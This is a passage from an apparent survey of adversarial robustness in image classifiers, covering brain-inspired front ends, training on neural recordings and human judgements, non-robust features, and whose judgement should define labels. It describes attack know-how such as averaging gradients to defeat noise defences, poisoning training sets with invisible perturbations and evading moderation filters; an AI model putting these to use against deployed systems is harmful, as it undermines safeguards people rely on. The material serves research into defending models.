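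VOneNet's creators reported that it was about as robust as adversarially trained networks. Su and Kempe attribute this result to testing with attacks that used one sixteenth of the standard perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, that budget would allow each pixel to change by at most half a grey level.

Noise also hinders the attacker because the gradient differs every time the network runs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise before each step. Su and Kempe averaged over ten draws per step in a projected gradient descent attack on small CIFAR-10 networks, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They also ran the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised networks.

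| First layer | Noise | Unaltered images | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model | Modelled on neurons | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 model | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters | Modelled on neurons | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets | None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets | Plain Gaussian | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Learned filters, with adversarial training | None | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

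AutoAttack is normally the harder test, but all three noisy networks in the table scored higher against it than against projected gradient descent, probably because the noise made AutoAttack less effective. A network is only as robust as its score under the most damaging attack, so the V1 model's robustness is at most 9.5%, compared with 26.2% for adversarial training. A network that gave the same answer to every picture would score 10%. An attack that averaged over more than ten draws of the noise might lower the noisy networks' scores further.

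The V1 model has almost no robustness without its noise, but noise alone isn't enough, because it does little for random filters. The filters don't have to come from neural data, though. The wavelet networks use a standard set of mathematical filters, and with plain noise they withstood the attacks far better than the V1 model, although their accuracy on unattacked images was considerably lower. Wavelets are localised stripe patterns much like Gabor filters, so stripe detectors may well matter even if matching them to macaque neurons does not.

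*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) takes the opposite view. Its tests include 75 combinations of corruption type and strength, so the disagreement may partly reflect the difference between ordinary image corruption and optimised attacks.

### Why noise helps against very small attacks

Noise and adversarial training protect a network in different ways. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, followed many slightly perturbed versions of a photograph through several ImageNet networks. In an adversarially trained network, the responses stayed close together from layer to layer. In VOneNet they spread out, as they did in a standard network. But VOneNet's noise also spreads out its responses to the unaltered photograph, so the two sets of responses overlap.

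For example, suppose a unit's response to a photograph varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a perturbation shifts its average by 0.1. The response distributions with and without the perturbation overlap by 96%, so the shift will have little effect on later layers, which learned to tolerate the noise. If the perturbation shifts the average by 3, the overlap falls to 13% and the noise no longer masks the shift. This would explain why VOneNet did well against tiny perturbations and badly at the standard budget.

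More noise hides larger perturbations but also more of the image. Dapello and colleagues built speech-recognition networks on the same principle and found that an intermediate amount of noise gave the best robustness. Noise helped even when used only during training, and helped more when also used during the attack and the test.

### Adding the retina

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, modelled the stages of vision before V1 with a fixed front end that imitates the retina and the relay station between the eye and the cortex. The front end adjusts each point for local brightness and compares that point with its surroundings. One of its pathways also adjusts for local contrast. They trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 categories, and tested them on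 corrupted versions of the photographs. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy over the same network without a biological front end.

| Rest of the network | V1 model | Retina model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.3% | 12.7% | 18.1% |
| VGG-16 | 2.8% | 13.7% | 20.7% |

A relative gain of 18% would take a network from 30% correct to about 35%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell slightly, to between 96% and 99% of its original level in the networks with the retina model. Combining the two front ends adds their gains together, which suggests they help with different kinds of corruption. However, these front ends do not model neural noise, and without it the V1 filters had almost no robustness in Su and Kempe's tests. The improvement on corrupted pictures is therefore no reason to expect robustness to optimised attacks.

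### Neural recordings as a second training task

Engineers can also let a network learn from neural recordings directly. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used recordings from 458 V1 neurons in two macaques that had viewed about 24,000 photographs. They fitted one network to these recordings and used it to predict V1 responses to the 100,000 training pictures in Tiny ImageNet. A second network then learned both to classify the pictures and to reproduce the predicted responses. The two tasks shared the network's early layers and the combined loss

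$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}L_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}L_{\text{neural}} + \log\sigma_c + \log\sigma_n.$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $L_{\text{neural}}$ is the mean squared error in reproducing the neural responses. The network learns $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_n$, which set each task's weight. Increasing $\sigma_n$ reduces the penalty for neural errors but increases the $\log\sigma_n$ term. For a fixed neural error, the total loss is lowest when $\sigma_n^2 = L_{\text{neural}}$, so an error of 4 gets a weight of 1/8 and an error of 1 gets a weight of 1/2. The classification weight adjusts similarly, which keeps either task from dominating the other.

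Safarani and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn to tolerate corrupted pictures from responses to clean ones. In place of the monkeys' responses, they trained a new network on the responses to clean pictures of a network whose early layers had learned from corrupted pictures. In most cases, the new network was nearly as tolerant as the first, though it had never seen a corrupted picture itself.

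Training on the monkey V1 recordings improved accuracy for 9 of 14 kinds of image corruption, mainly noise, blur and digital damage such as compression. It didn't help with weather effects such as fog. Training on shuffled responses brought no benefit, so the improvement depended on pairing each response with the right picture. This is good evidence that V1 recordings contain information that helps models handle ordinary corruption, but the study did not test optimised attacks.

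In 2022, Dapello and colleagues trained networks to match recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, then tested them with white-box attacks. According to Qian and colleagues' summary, matching IT made the networks more robust and their behaviour more like people's. This is the most direct support for copying primate vision, because both improvements followed from matching the neural data. It is also compatible with Qian and colleagues' own finding that robust networks resemble monkeys no more than standard networks do, since matching IT and adversarial training might produce robustness in different ways.

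Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, note that the IT study used a penalty called centred kernel alignment. It measures whether pictures that produce similar responses in one system also do so in another, so no model unit has to match a particular neuron.

Their own study replaced monkey recordings with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. Ten people had viewed 16,540 photographs of objects while 17 electrodes over the back of the head recorded their EEG. The researchers trained versions of ResNet-50 to classify the photographs and predict the EEG signal, using almost the same combined loss as Safarani and colleagues. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent and with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for small changes to an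 image that cause an error.

The networks withstood attacks slightly but consistently better than a ResNet-50 trained only to classify. Shuffled EEG and random numbers also helped, though the most robust network did best with real EEG. The brain data therefore contributed only the difference between real and shuffled EEG, which is smaller than the total gain. The researchers consider the gains surprising for attacks as strong as an L2 budget of 1, but that budget changes each pixel of a 224 by 224 image by only about 0.7 grey levels on average, a third of what the usual training budget of 3 allows.

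They also trained 720 networks, varying the design, the person whose EEG was used and the random start. Networks that predicted EEG better tended to be more robust, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. The link was strongest for brain activity around a tenth of a second after the picture appeared. But the networks include only 24 designs, and some designs may both predict EEG better and be more robust, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison with shuffled EEG.

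### Copying one statistic of V1

A looser approach copies only an overall property of neural activity. The joint activity of many neurons can be split into independent patterns, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. In mouse V1, the variance of the $n$th pattern falls roughly as $1/n$, so the 100th pattern has about one-tenth as much variance as the 10th. Later patterns tend to carry finer detail. If the variance fell more slowly, theory predicts that tiny changes in a picture could produce enormous changes in the response.

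Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, penalised networks for departing from this $1/n$ rule. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the penalty made a network with a single hidden layer significantly more robust, even though it had not trained on any perturbed images. In deeper networks, forcing an intermediate layer to have equal variance in every pattern made the network fragile, and in one design a penalty on the last layer could not fix this. The gains were far from the best available and were shown only on MNIST, but the method required no neural recordings for individual pictures.

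Adversarial training can also make networks more like V1, even without neural data. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found that adversarially trained networks predicted macaque V1 responses better than standard ones. The variance of the adversarially trained networks' activity fell slightly faster across successive principal components, though still much more slowly than in V1, and their units responded less often to very fine stripes.

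One plausible explanation is that both V1 and robust networks give less weight to fine detail, which an attacker can easily change. If so, an engineer could get some of the benefit without brain data by favouring coarse features. But the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that removing VOneNet's filters for the finest stripes made it less robust to white-box attacks, though more accurate on blurred pictures.

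### Human judgements as labels

Human judgements can provide more information for training than a single category name. A soft label records how people's answers divide, such as 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". The loss is then $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of people who chose category $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability the network gives it. With the ordinary label "cat", a network that gives 99% to "cat" and 1% to "dog" has a loss of 0.01, and one that gives them 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.36. With the soft label, the losses are 1.39 and 0.61, so training favours the network whose probabilities match the split in people's answers.

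Soft labels on ambiguous pictures could help a network place category boundaries where people do, which adversarial training does not ensure. Reznik and colleagues collected ten judgements per image, which would provide such labels. But a soft label, like an ordinary one, specifies the answer only for its own picture. A network can match people's 70% for "cat" on the original picture and still give "cat" a probability of 1% after a change of two grey levels.

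Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used human judgements of similarity instead of category names. The judgements come from a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. A standard network may group a lizard with plants because of its colour and texture, whereas people would group it with other animals. Their method, AligNet, extends such judgements to a large set of photographs.

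1. Adjust the features of a large vision model so that it predicts people's odd-one-out choices. This is the teacher.
2. Use the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into meaningful clusters, and draw groups of three from them.
3. Have the teacher give each group a soft label, recording how likely each picture is to be the odd one out.
4. Fine-tune other vision models to reproduce these soft labels.

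The teacher predicted 61.7% of people's choices, close to the noise ceiling of 66.7%. On a new set of comparisons between broadly different things, fine-tuning raised the models' agreement with people's majority choice from 36–57% to 66–69%. The fine-tuned models also tended to be less certain about comparisons that took people longer, with correlations of about 0.5, while the original models showed almost no such relationship.

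The models also classified unfamiliar photographs more accurately. They improved on BREEDS, a group of tests in which the test pictures show different subtypes from the training pictures, such as other breeds of dog, and gained up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A photographs are called "adversarial" because researchers selected ones that models tend to misclassify, but the researchers did not alter the pixels to mislead the model being tested.

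A model can handle unusual photographs well and still fail under an optimised attack. A photograph test measures how often the model fails on existing pictures, while an attack searches for a failure around each picture. If only one direction in a million leads to an error, a natural photograph will rarely lie along it, but an attacker who follows the gradient can find it. DreamSim, for example, learns from human similarity judgements, yet a small attack removed nearly all of its agreement with people. AligNet's training signal has the same gap, because its soft labels cover only unaltered photographs, not small pixel changes to them.

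### Training on changes that people tolerate

The most direct way to use human invariance is to train the network to ignore a change that doesn't affect people's answers. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, did this with semi-transparent patterns of coloured polygons, like those some websites use to tell people from bots. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for three epochs (passes through the training images) and added a mask of triangles to half of the pictures. The masks had an opacity of 64 out of 255.

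They then tested people and models on ten categories that are easy to tell apart, using denser hexagon masks. Six people each classified 25 pictures at every opacity, with no time limit.

| | No mask | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on masks | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
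| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy under the heaviest mask by 61 points, although the network had been trained on neither hexagons nor such strong masks. At opacities of 64 and 96, the fine-tuned network scored slightly higher than people, although Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people beat every model. With 150 human answers per opacity, those differences amount to two or three answers. People led this network by more than a few answers only under the heaviest mask.

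The fine-tuned networks also handled pentagons, rotated masks and 20-sided polygons, but they did worse with unfamiliar colours. A network trained on two colour schemes did better on a third than a network trained on one, but it still lost accuracy. People's tolerance presumably doesn't depend on practice with each colour, so the network learned a narrower invariance than people's. Training within an LPIPS budget carried over better to unfamiliar attacks, perhaps because the search for adversarial images could produce many kinds of change.

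People's answers in this study confirmed that the masks left the objects recognisable, but these answers were not used in the training loss, which relied on ordinary ImageNet labels. The result therefore supports using human judgement as a standard for labels more than training models to copy how people see. DINOv2-B, a larger network trained on 142 million selected photographs without labels, did nearly as well with no training on masks, so better general training can also produce human-like tolerance of a particular change.

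The masks were also fixed in advance, and the researchers left gradient-based attacks for future work. An attacker who could optimise the colours would probably find more damaging masks.

### Compared with plain adversarial training

Adversarial training is clearly better than the biological methods at making models robust to optimised attacks. In Su and Kempe's small networks, it was nearly three times as effective as the V1 model at the same budget, with about the same accuracy on clean pictures. Larger networks on the leaderboards withstand attacks of 4 grey levels on more than 60% of ImageNet pictures, while the EEG study reports modest gains against attacks of less than one grey level. The biological methods don't require computing attacks during training, so they could still be a useful addition that takes little compute, if their gains persisted on top of adversarial training.

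Human data has a clearer advantage in improving agreement with people, where adversarial training is weak. Reznik and colleagues compared robust models with people on a scale that takes confidence into account. The 17 models not used to create the images scored between 0.28 and 0.52, while the noise ceiling was between 0.74 and 0.79. Training on human similarity judgements directly improves agreement with people, at least for natural pictures. Adversarial training and human data each supply something the other lacks, so the sensible experiment is to combine them and measure both robustness under attack and agreement with people.

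### What can a network learn from neurons that are easy to perturb?

Single IT sites seem no more stable than the units of a robust network, so exceptionally stable neurons can't explain the gains from training on neural recordings.

The units of a standard network are far more sensitive than IT sites, so copying IT could make the network more stable even though IT is an imperfect target. It could remove much of the excess sensitivity without making the network as stable as a person, which would explain why the gains are real but limited. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with the brain, as the results with shuffled EEG suggest.

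The choice of training pictures also limits the gains. The macaque V1 and EEG studies used responses to ordinary photographs, which reveal little about how neurons respond to perturbed ones. In the earlier example of a neuron that responds only to the outline of a face, the model's false weight on texture raises its squared error on natural photographs by only 9% of the neuron's variance. Recording noise can hide an error that small, but an attacker can still exploit the weight on texture. Training on neural data can thus bring a network's responses to photographs close to the brain's while leaving most of its vulnerability in place.

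Recordings of responses to perturbed pictures would address this more directly. The six-day experiment on macaque IT produced such recordings, but used them to improve the attack. A network could instead learn from them which perturbations the neurons respond to and which they ignore. But it would also copy the neurons' weaknesses, including responses that change when the picture still looks the same to people. The network would therefore also need human labels to keep those changes from altering its answer.

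## When should a model not ignore what people ignore?

Training a model to ignore what people ignore helps only if people are right to ignore it. They are right for most everyday pictures, because people defined the categories. But images also contain patterns that nobody sees and that predict the correct label, and a model that learns to ignore them may lose real evidence.

### Why people are usually the right standard

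People decide which pictures count as "shower curtains" and "garbage trucks", so a model that disagrees with everyone who looks at a picture has probably got the category wrong. People who use a vision system also expect it to agree with what they see, and they can't check an answer that depends on something invisible to them.

Attackers give engineers a more practical reason. Zimmerli and colleagues mention content moderation, where someone can alter a banned picture so that an automatic filter misses it but people still recognise what it shows. The attack is useful only because viewers can recognise what the filter misses. If the change also hid the content from them, the picture would do little harm.

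Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes two physical attacks. Stickers on a stop sign made a recognition system classify it as a yield sign, and glasses with a printed pattern made face-recognition software identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. People see the stickers and the glasses but disregard them because they know that graffiti doesn't change what a sign means and that glasses don't change who is wearing them.

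### Patterns that predict the label but that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that models fail under attack largely because they respond to patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to average zero. With two categories, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful but non-robust if

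$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] < 0.$$

Such a feature predicts the correct label on ordinary images, but an attacker within the perturbation budget can make it indicate a wrong one. Ordinary training doesn't favor ears or a tail over a faint pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

To test this, the researchers built a training set with most non-robust features removed. They started each image from a randomly chosen photograph and, as in making a model metamer, adjusted it to match the activity that a different photograph produced in a late layer of a robust network. They gave the result the label of the photograph they had matched. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without any adversarial examples, turned out fairly robust.

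The researchers built another training set in which only non-robust features matched the label. They might perturb a picture of a cat slightly until a standard network classified it as a deer, then label it "deer". They chose the wrong category at random in one version and always used the next category on the list in the other, so cats became "deer" and deer became "dogs". To a person, nearly every label in these sets looks wrong. The researchers then trained new networks on the sets and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

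| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed toward a random category and labelled with it | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward the next category and labelled with it | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that learned from the visible content would call a real deer a "dog". The networks classified many real photographs correctly because they had learned the faint patterns instead.

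Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability is a "human" phenomenon. People choose which changes a model should ignore, but the data contain useful patterns that those changes can alter. Adversarial training therefore removes mistakes and also imposes a human preference about what counts as evidence.

### Are these patterns real?

Goh (2019) suggested in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a perturbation toward "deer" might carry faint traces of the features people use, and that a new network could learn from them. Such traces explained at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a test with random categories. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that leaked traces cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy in the version with shifted labels, because the visible features there consistently support the wrong answer and a small perturbation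 is too weak to reverse them.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial images contain no useful pattern. The attack searched for changes that would fool one network while ten similar networks kept the original answer. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas an ordinary attack fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment, a network trained on these images classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

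The bugs are rarer among larger attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network and checked how much each successful perturbation also changed the outputs of four identically trained networks. They counted a change as negligible if it was less than a tenth of the usual difference between pictures from the two categories. With changes of up to 3 grey levels, about 40% of the successful perturbations had a negligible effect on the other networks. At the usual budget of 8 grey levels, only 0.2% did, so nearly all successful attacks on a standard network at that budget exploit patterns that other networks have also learned.

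Buckner argues that a pattern may be an artefact of the way an instrument processes the world, rather than a real property of the object or random noise. A lens flare reliably indicates a bright light, but the scene contains no floating discs. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where the flickering sunlight reliably set off a visual migraine. The shimmering shape predicted the forest perfectly but wasn't part of it. But some animals see colours in bird plumage that looks plain to people, so human blindness to a pattern doesn't make it an artefact.

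Buckner suggests that one way to tell them apart is to check whether very different methods find the same pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used the metamer-like procedure to make robust and non-robust versions of image sets, then trained networks on them in four ways, one with labels and three without, for example by removing noise from pictures. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, compared with what the same kind of network learned from natural pictures.

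| Training images from Tiny ImageNet | Learning from labels | Learning to remove noise |
|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 88% | 86% |
| Non-robust features | 65% | 14% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for only one way of learning. Their result is evidence against treating these features as general knowledge about objects. But a network that learns to remove noise is likely to discard faint, noise-like patterns whether or not they predict the label, so a pattern it discards could still indicate a disease.

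In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a mechanism that would make many of these patterns artefacts of the network. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting their internal representations overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "deer" by 0.05, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises "deer" by 0.5, although the picture contains nothing deer-like. In small artificial networks, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from a real image classifier is indirect, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition there.

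### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%, roughly doubling the error rate. Bunzel found a somewhat larger average accuracy gap on ImageNet. The leading robust network for CIFAR-10 comes within about a point of a standard one, but it took far more computing.

A simple example shows how such a loss can arise. Suppose a visible cue averages +1 on dogs and −1 on cats, with a standard deviation of 1. An invisible cue averages +0.1 on dogs and −0.1 on cats, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it separates the animals better. An attacker can shift the two cues by a combined L2 distance of 0.2.

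| Evidence the model uses | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cue only | 84% | 79% |
| Both cues, weighted for best ordinary accuracy | 99% | 9% |

Giving up the invisible cue lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 15 points, and a larger network could not recover them. Ilyas and colleagues point out that for some kinds of data, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it. Gorton and Lewis suggest another reason that robust networks lose some accuracy. If a robust network has to avoid superposition, it has room for fewer features, and a larger network could make up for that. The strong results of very large robust networks fit this explanation, though those networks also had more training data.

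Removing bugs seems to involve a much smaller trade-off. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that small changes to its weights do not raise its error much. At 3 grey levels, the share of successful attacks with a negligible effect on other networks fell from 40% to 16%. The average L2 change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Earlier work they cite found that this method gives some protection against small attacks without lowering ordinary accuracy. Nobody has a reason to keep the bugs, so the choice between human and non-human standards matters mainly for patterns that predict the label.

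Adversarial training can make a model discard real information. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to reproduce 100 numbers, of which 30 were strong signals and 70 were thirty times weaker. In every setting tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak signals, even where a standard network kept all 100. Dropping them added little error, because the error from losing a signal grows with the square of its size, so each weak signal counted about 900 times less than a strong one. In a medical scan, however, a weak signal may matter as much as a strong one.

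### A medical scan and a road sign

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, and biopsies later show that 100 of the patients had a tumour. Radiologists find 80 of the tumours from their shape and raise no false alarms. A faint texture, about two grey levels deep, appears on 15 of the 20 scans where they missed a tumour and on 9 of the 900 healthy ones. A model that uses both shape and texture finds 95 tumours and raises 9 false alarms.

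This model makes 24 errors when the hospital scores it against the radiologists' answers, while a model that copies the radiologists makes none. When the hospital scores both against the biopsies, this model misses 5 tumours and the copy misses 20, so what the radiologists overlook is clearly the wrong guide to what a model should ignore here.

Using biopsies as labels doesn't fully solve the problem. If adversarial training lets the simulated attacker change each pixel by up to four grey levels, the attacker can erase the texture from a scan with a tumour or add it to a healthy one without changing the label. The model therefore learns not to rely on the texture. A hospital worried about tampering could instead protect the image files, for example with digital signatures, and keep the diagnostic signal. The model would still have to handle ordinary noise and differences between scanners.

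The texture might also be an artefact. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust patterns entangled with the features people use from those that are accidents of the dataset. If the hospital sends its sickest patients to one particular scanner, that machine's texture will predict tumours at that hospital but not elsewhere. Before trusting the model, the hospital should test it on scans from other hospitals, and scan some of the same patients on two machines to see whether the texture comes from the patient or the machine.

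A road sign is different, because it means "stop" only if drivers read it that way. No later test, like a biopsy, could show that all the drivers had misread it. If the paint from one factory gave stop signs a faint texture, the texture might predict "stop" very well in the training photographs, but a car should still ignore it. When the texture and the lettering disagree, other drivers will follow the lettering, and anyone could fool a car that relied on the texture by printing it on a sticker.

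Invisible patterns also let an attacker corrupt a training set that looks correct to a person inspecting it. Nakkiran calculates from Ilyas and colleagues' results that tiny changes to every CIFAR-10 training picture, with all the labels left correct, could make the trained network give a specific wrong label, such as "bird" for a cat, 43.7% of the time. Engineers who don't control where their training images come from therefore have a strong reason to accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a model that ignores these patterns.

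### Whose judgement counts?

What people see can change with how long they look, as it did for some of the perturbed pictures. The right viewing time depends on how the answer will be used. A car should predict whether another driver will brake based on how the sign looks at a glance, but it should base its own braking on the answer a careful reader would give.

One person's answer is a poor standard because people have lapses and peculiarities, but a majority label can hide real disagreement. Buckner's example is a photograph of a dress that people argued about online in 2015. The same light reached everyone's eyes, yet some people saw a blue dress and others a gold one, because the visual system corrects colours for the lighting it assumes. If six viewers in ten say "blue", a majority label counts the other four as wrong. A filter for threatening pictures may need to take the minority seriously,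 since a threat can be real even if only four people in ten recognise it.

Laypeople and experts ignore different things. A novice may overlook the wing spots that set one moth species apart, and a model trained to match novices would overlook them too. Experts are the better reference for species, diseases and other categories that depend on specialist knowledge. For a road sign or a warning label, the better reference is the ordinary reader, because the design has failed if only an expert can understand it. Even experts can overlook the same feature, like the radiologists who missed the texture.

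### One altered cat, three possible answers

Buckner reprints a picture from the 2018 experiments with hurried viewers. It is a perturbed photograph of a cat that people often classified as a dog. If a model also answers "dog", whether it is right depends on the standard used to judge it.

| Standard | Correct output | Verdict on "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| What the photographed object was | "Cat" | Wrong, and so are the people who agree |
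| What people now see | "Dog", if most of the chosen viewers say so | Right |
| Admitting doubt | "Uncertain" | Too confident |

If someone wants to know about the world, for example to find a lost pet, the right standard is which animal was photographed. Applying that standard requires a record of where the picture came from, because the altered pixels may no longer show which animal it was. Adversarial training follows this standard in practice, since it keeps the original label even on invalid adversarial images. The standard doesn't apply if an attacker builds a picture from random noise, because no animal was photographed. Buckner argues that there is usually no fact about what artificially generated images "really" show, and then people's answers may be the only standard left.

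What people see in the altered picture is the right standard if its effect on viewers matters, as in content moderation. But that standard depends on who the reference viewer is and how long they look. An altered picture of a cat might be a "dog" to someone who sees it for 63 milliseconds and a "cat" to someone who studies it.

"Uncertain" is a decision not to classify the image, and whether it is the best output depends on the losses from a wrong answer and from having a person check. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a human check has a loss of 0.2. If the model gives "dog" a 60% chance, answering "dog" has an expected loss of 0.4, so "uncertain" is the better output. The model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. This rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and adversarial attacks often produce wrong answers with high confidence. The system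 may therefore need other evidence of tampering, such as disagreement between several models or a missing file signature.

Letting a model answer "uncertain" doesn't remove the boundaries between answers either, because the "uncertain" pictures form another class, like the unlabelled ones in Dai and Gifford's thought experiment. An attacker could push harmless pictures into that class to flood the human reviewers with work. Dai and Gifford leave open whether similar limits apply to the graded scores a model computes before it chooses an answer, which can change gradually even where the final label has to flip.

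Participants in online discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have asked whether human judgement, including judgement about values, has adversarial inputs. If it does, a system that searches for whatever people approve of could exploit their errors, much as an optimised perturbation leads them to see the wrong animal. The vision experiments make this plausible for perceptual judgements, but they are weak evidence about decisions that people have time to discuss and check. Builders of image datasets should keep the original photograph, the biopsy result or some other independent record wherever one exists, because a mistake that everyone shares can't be detected if people's answers alone define the label.
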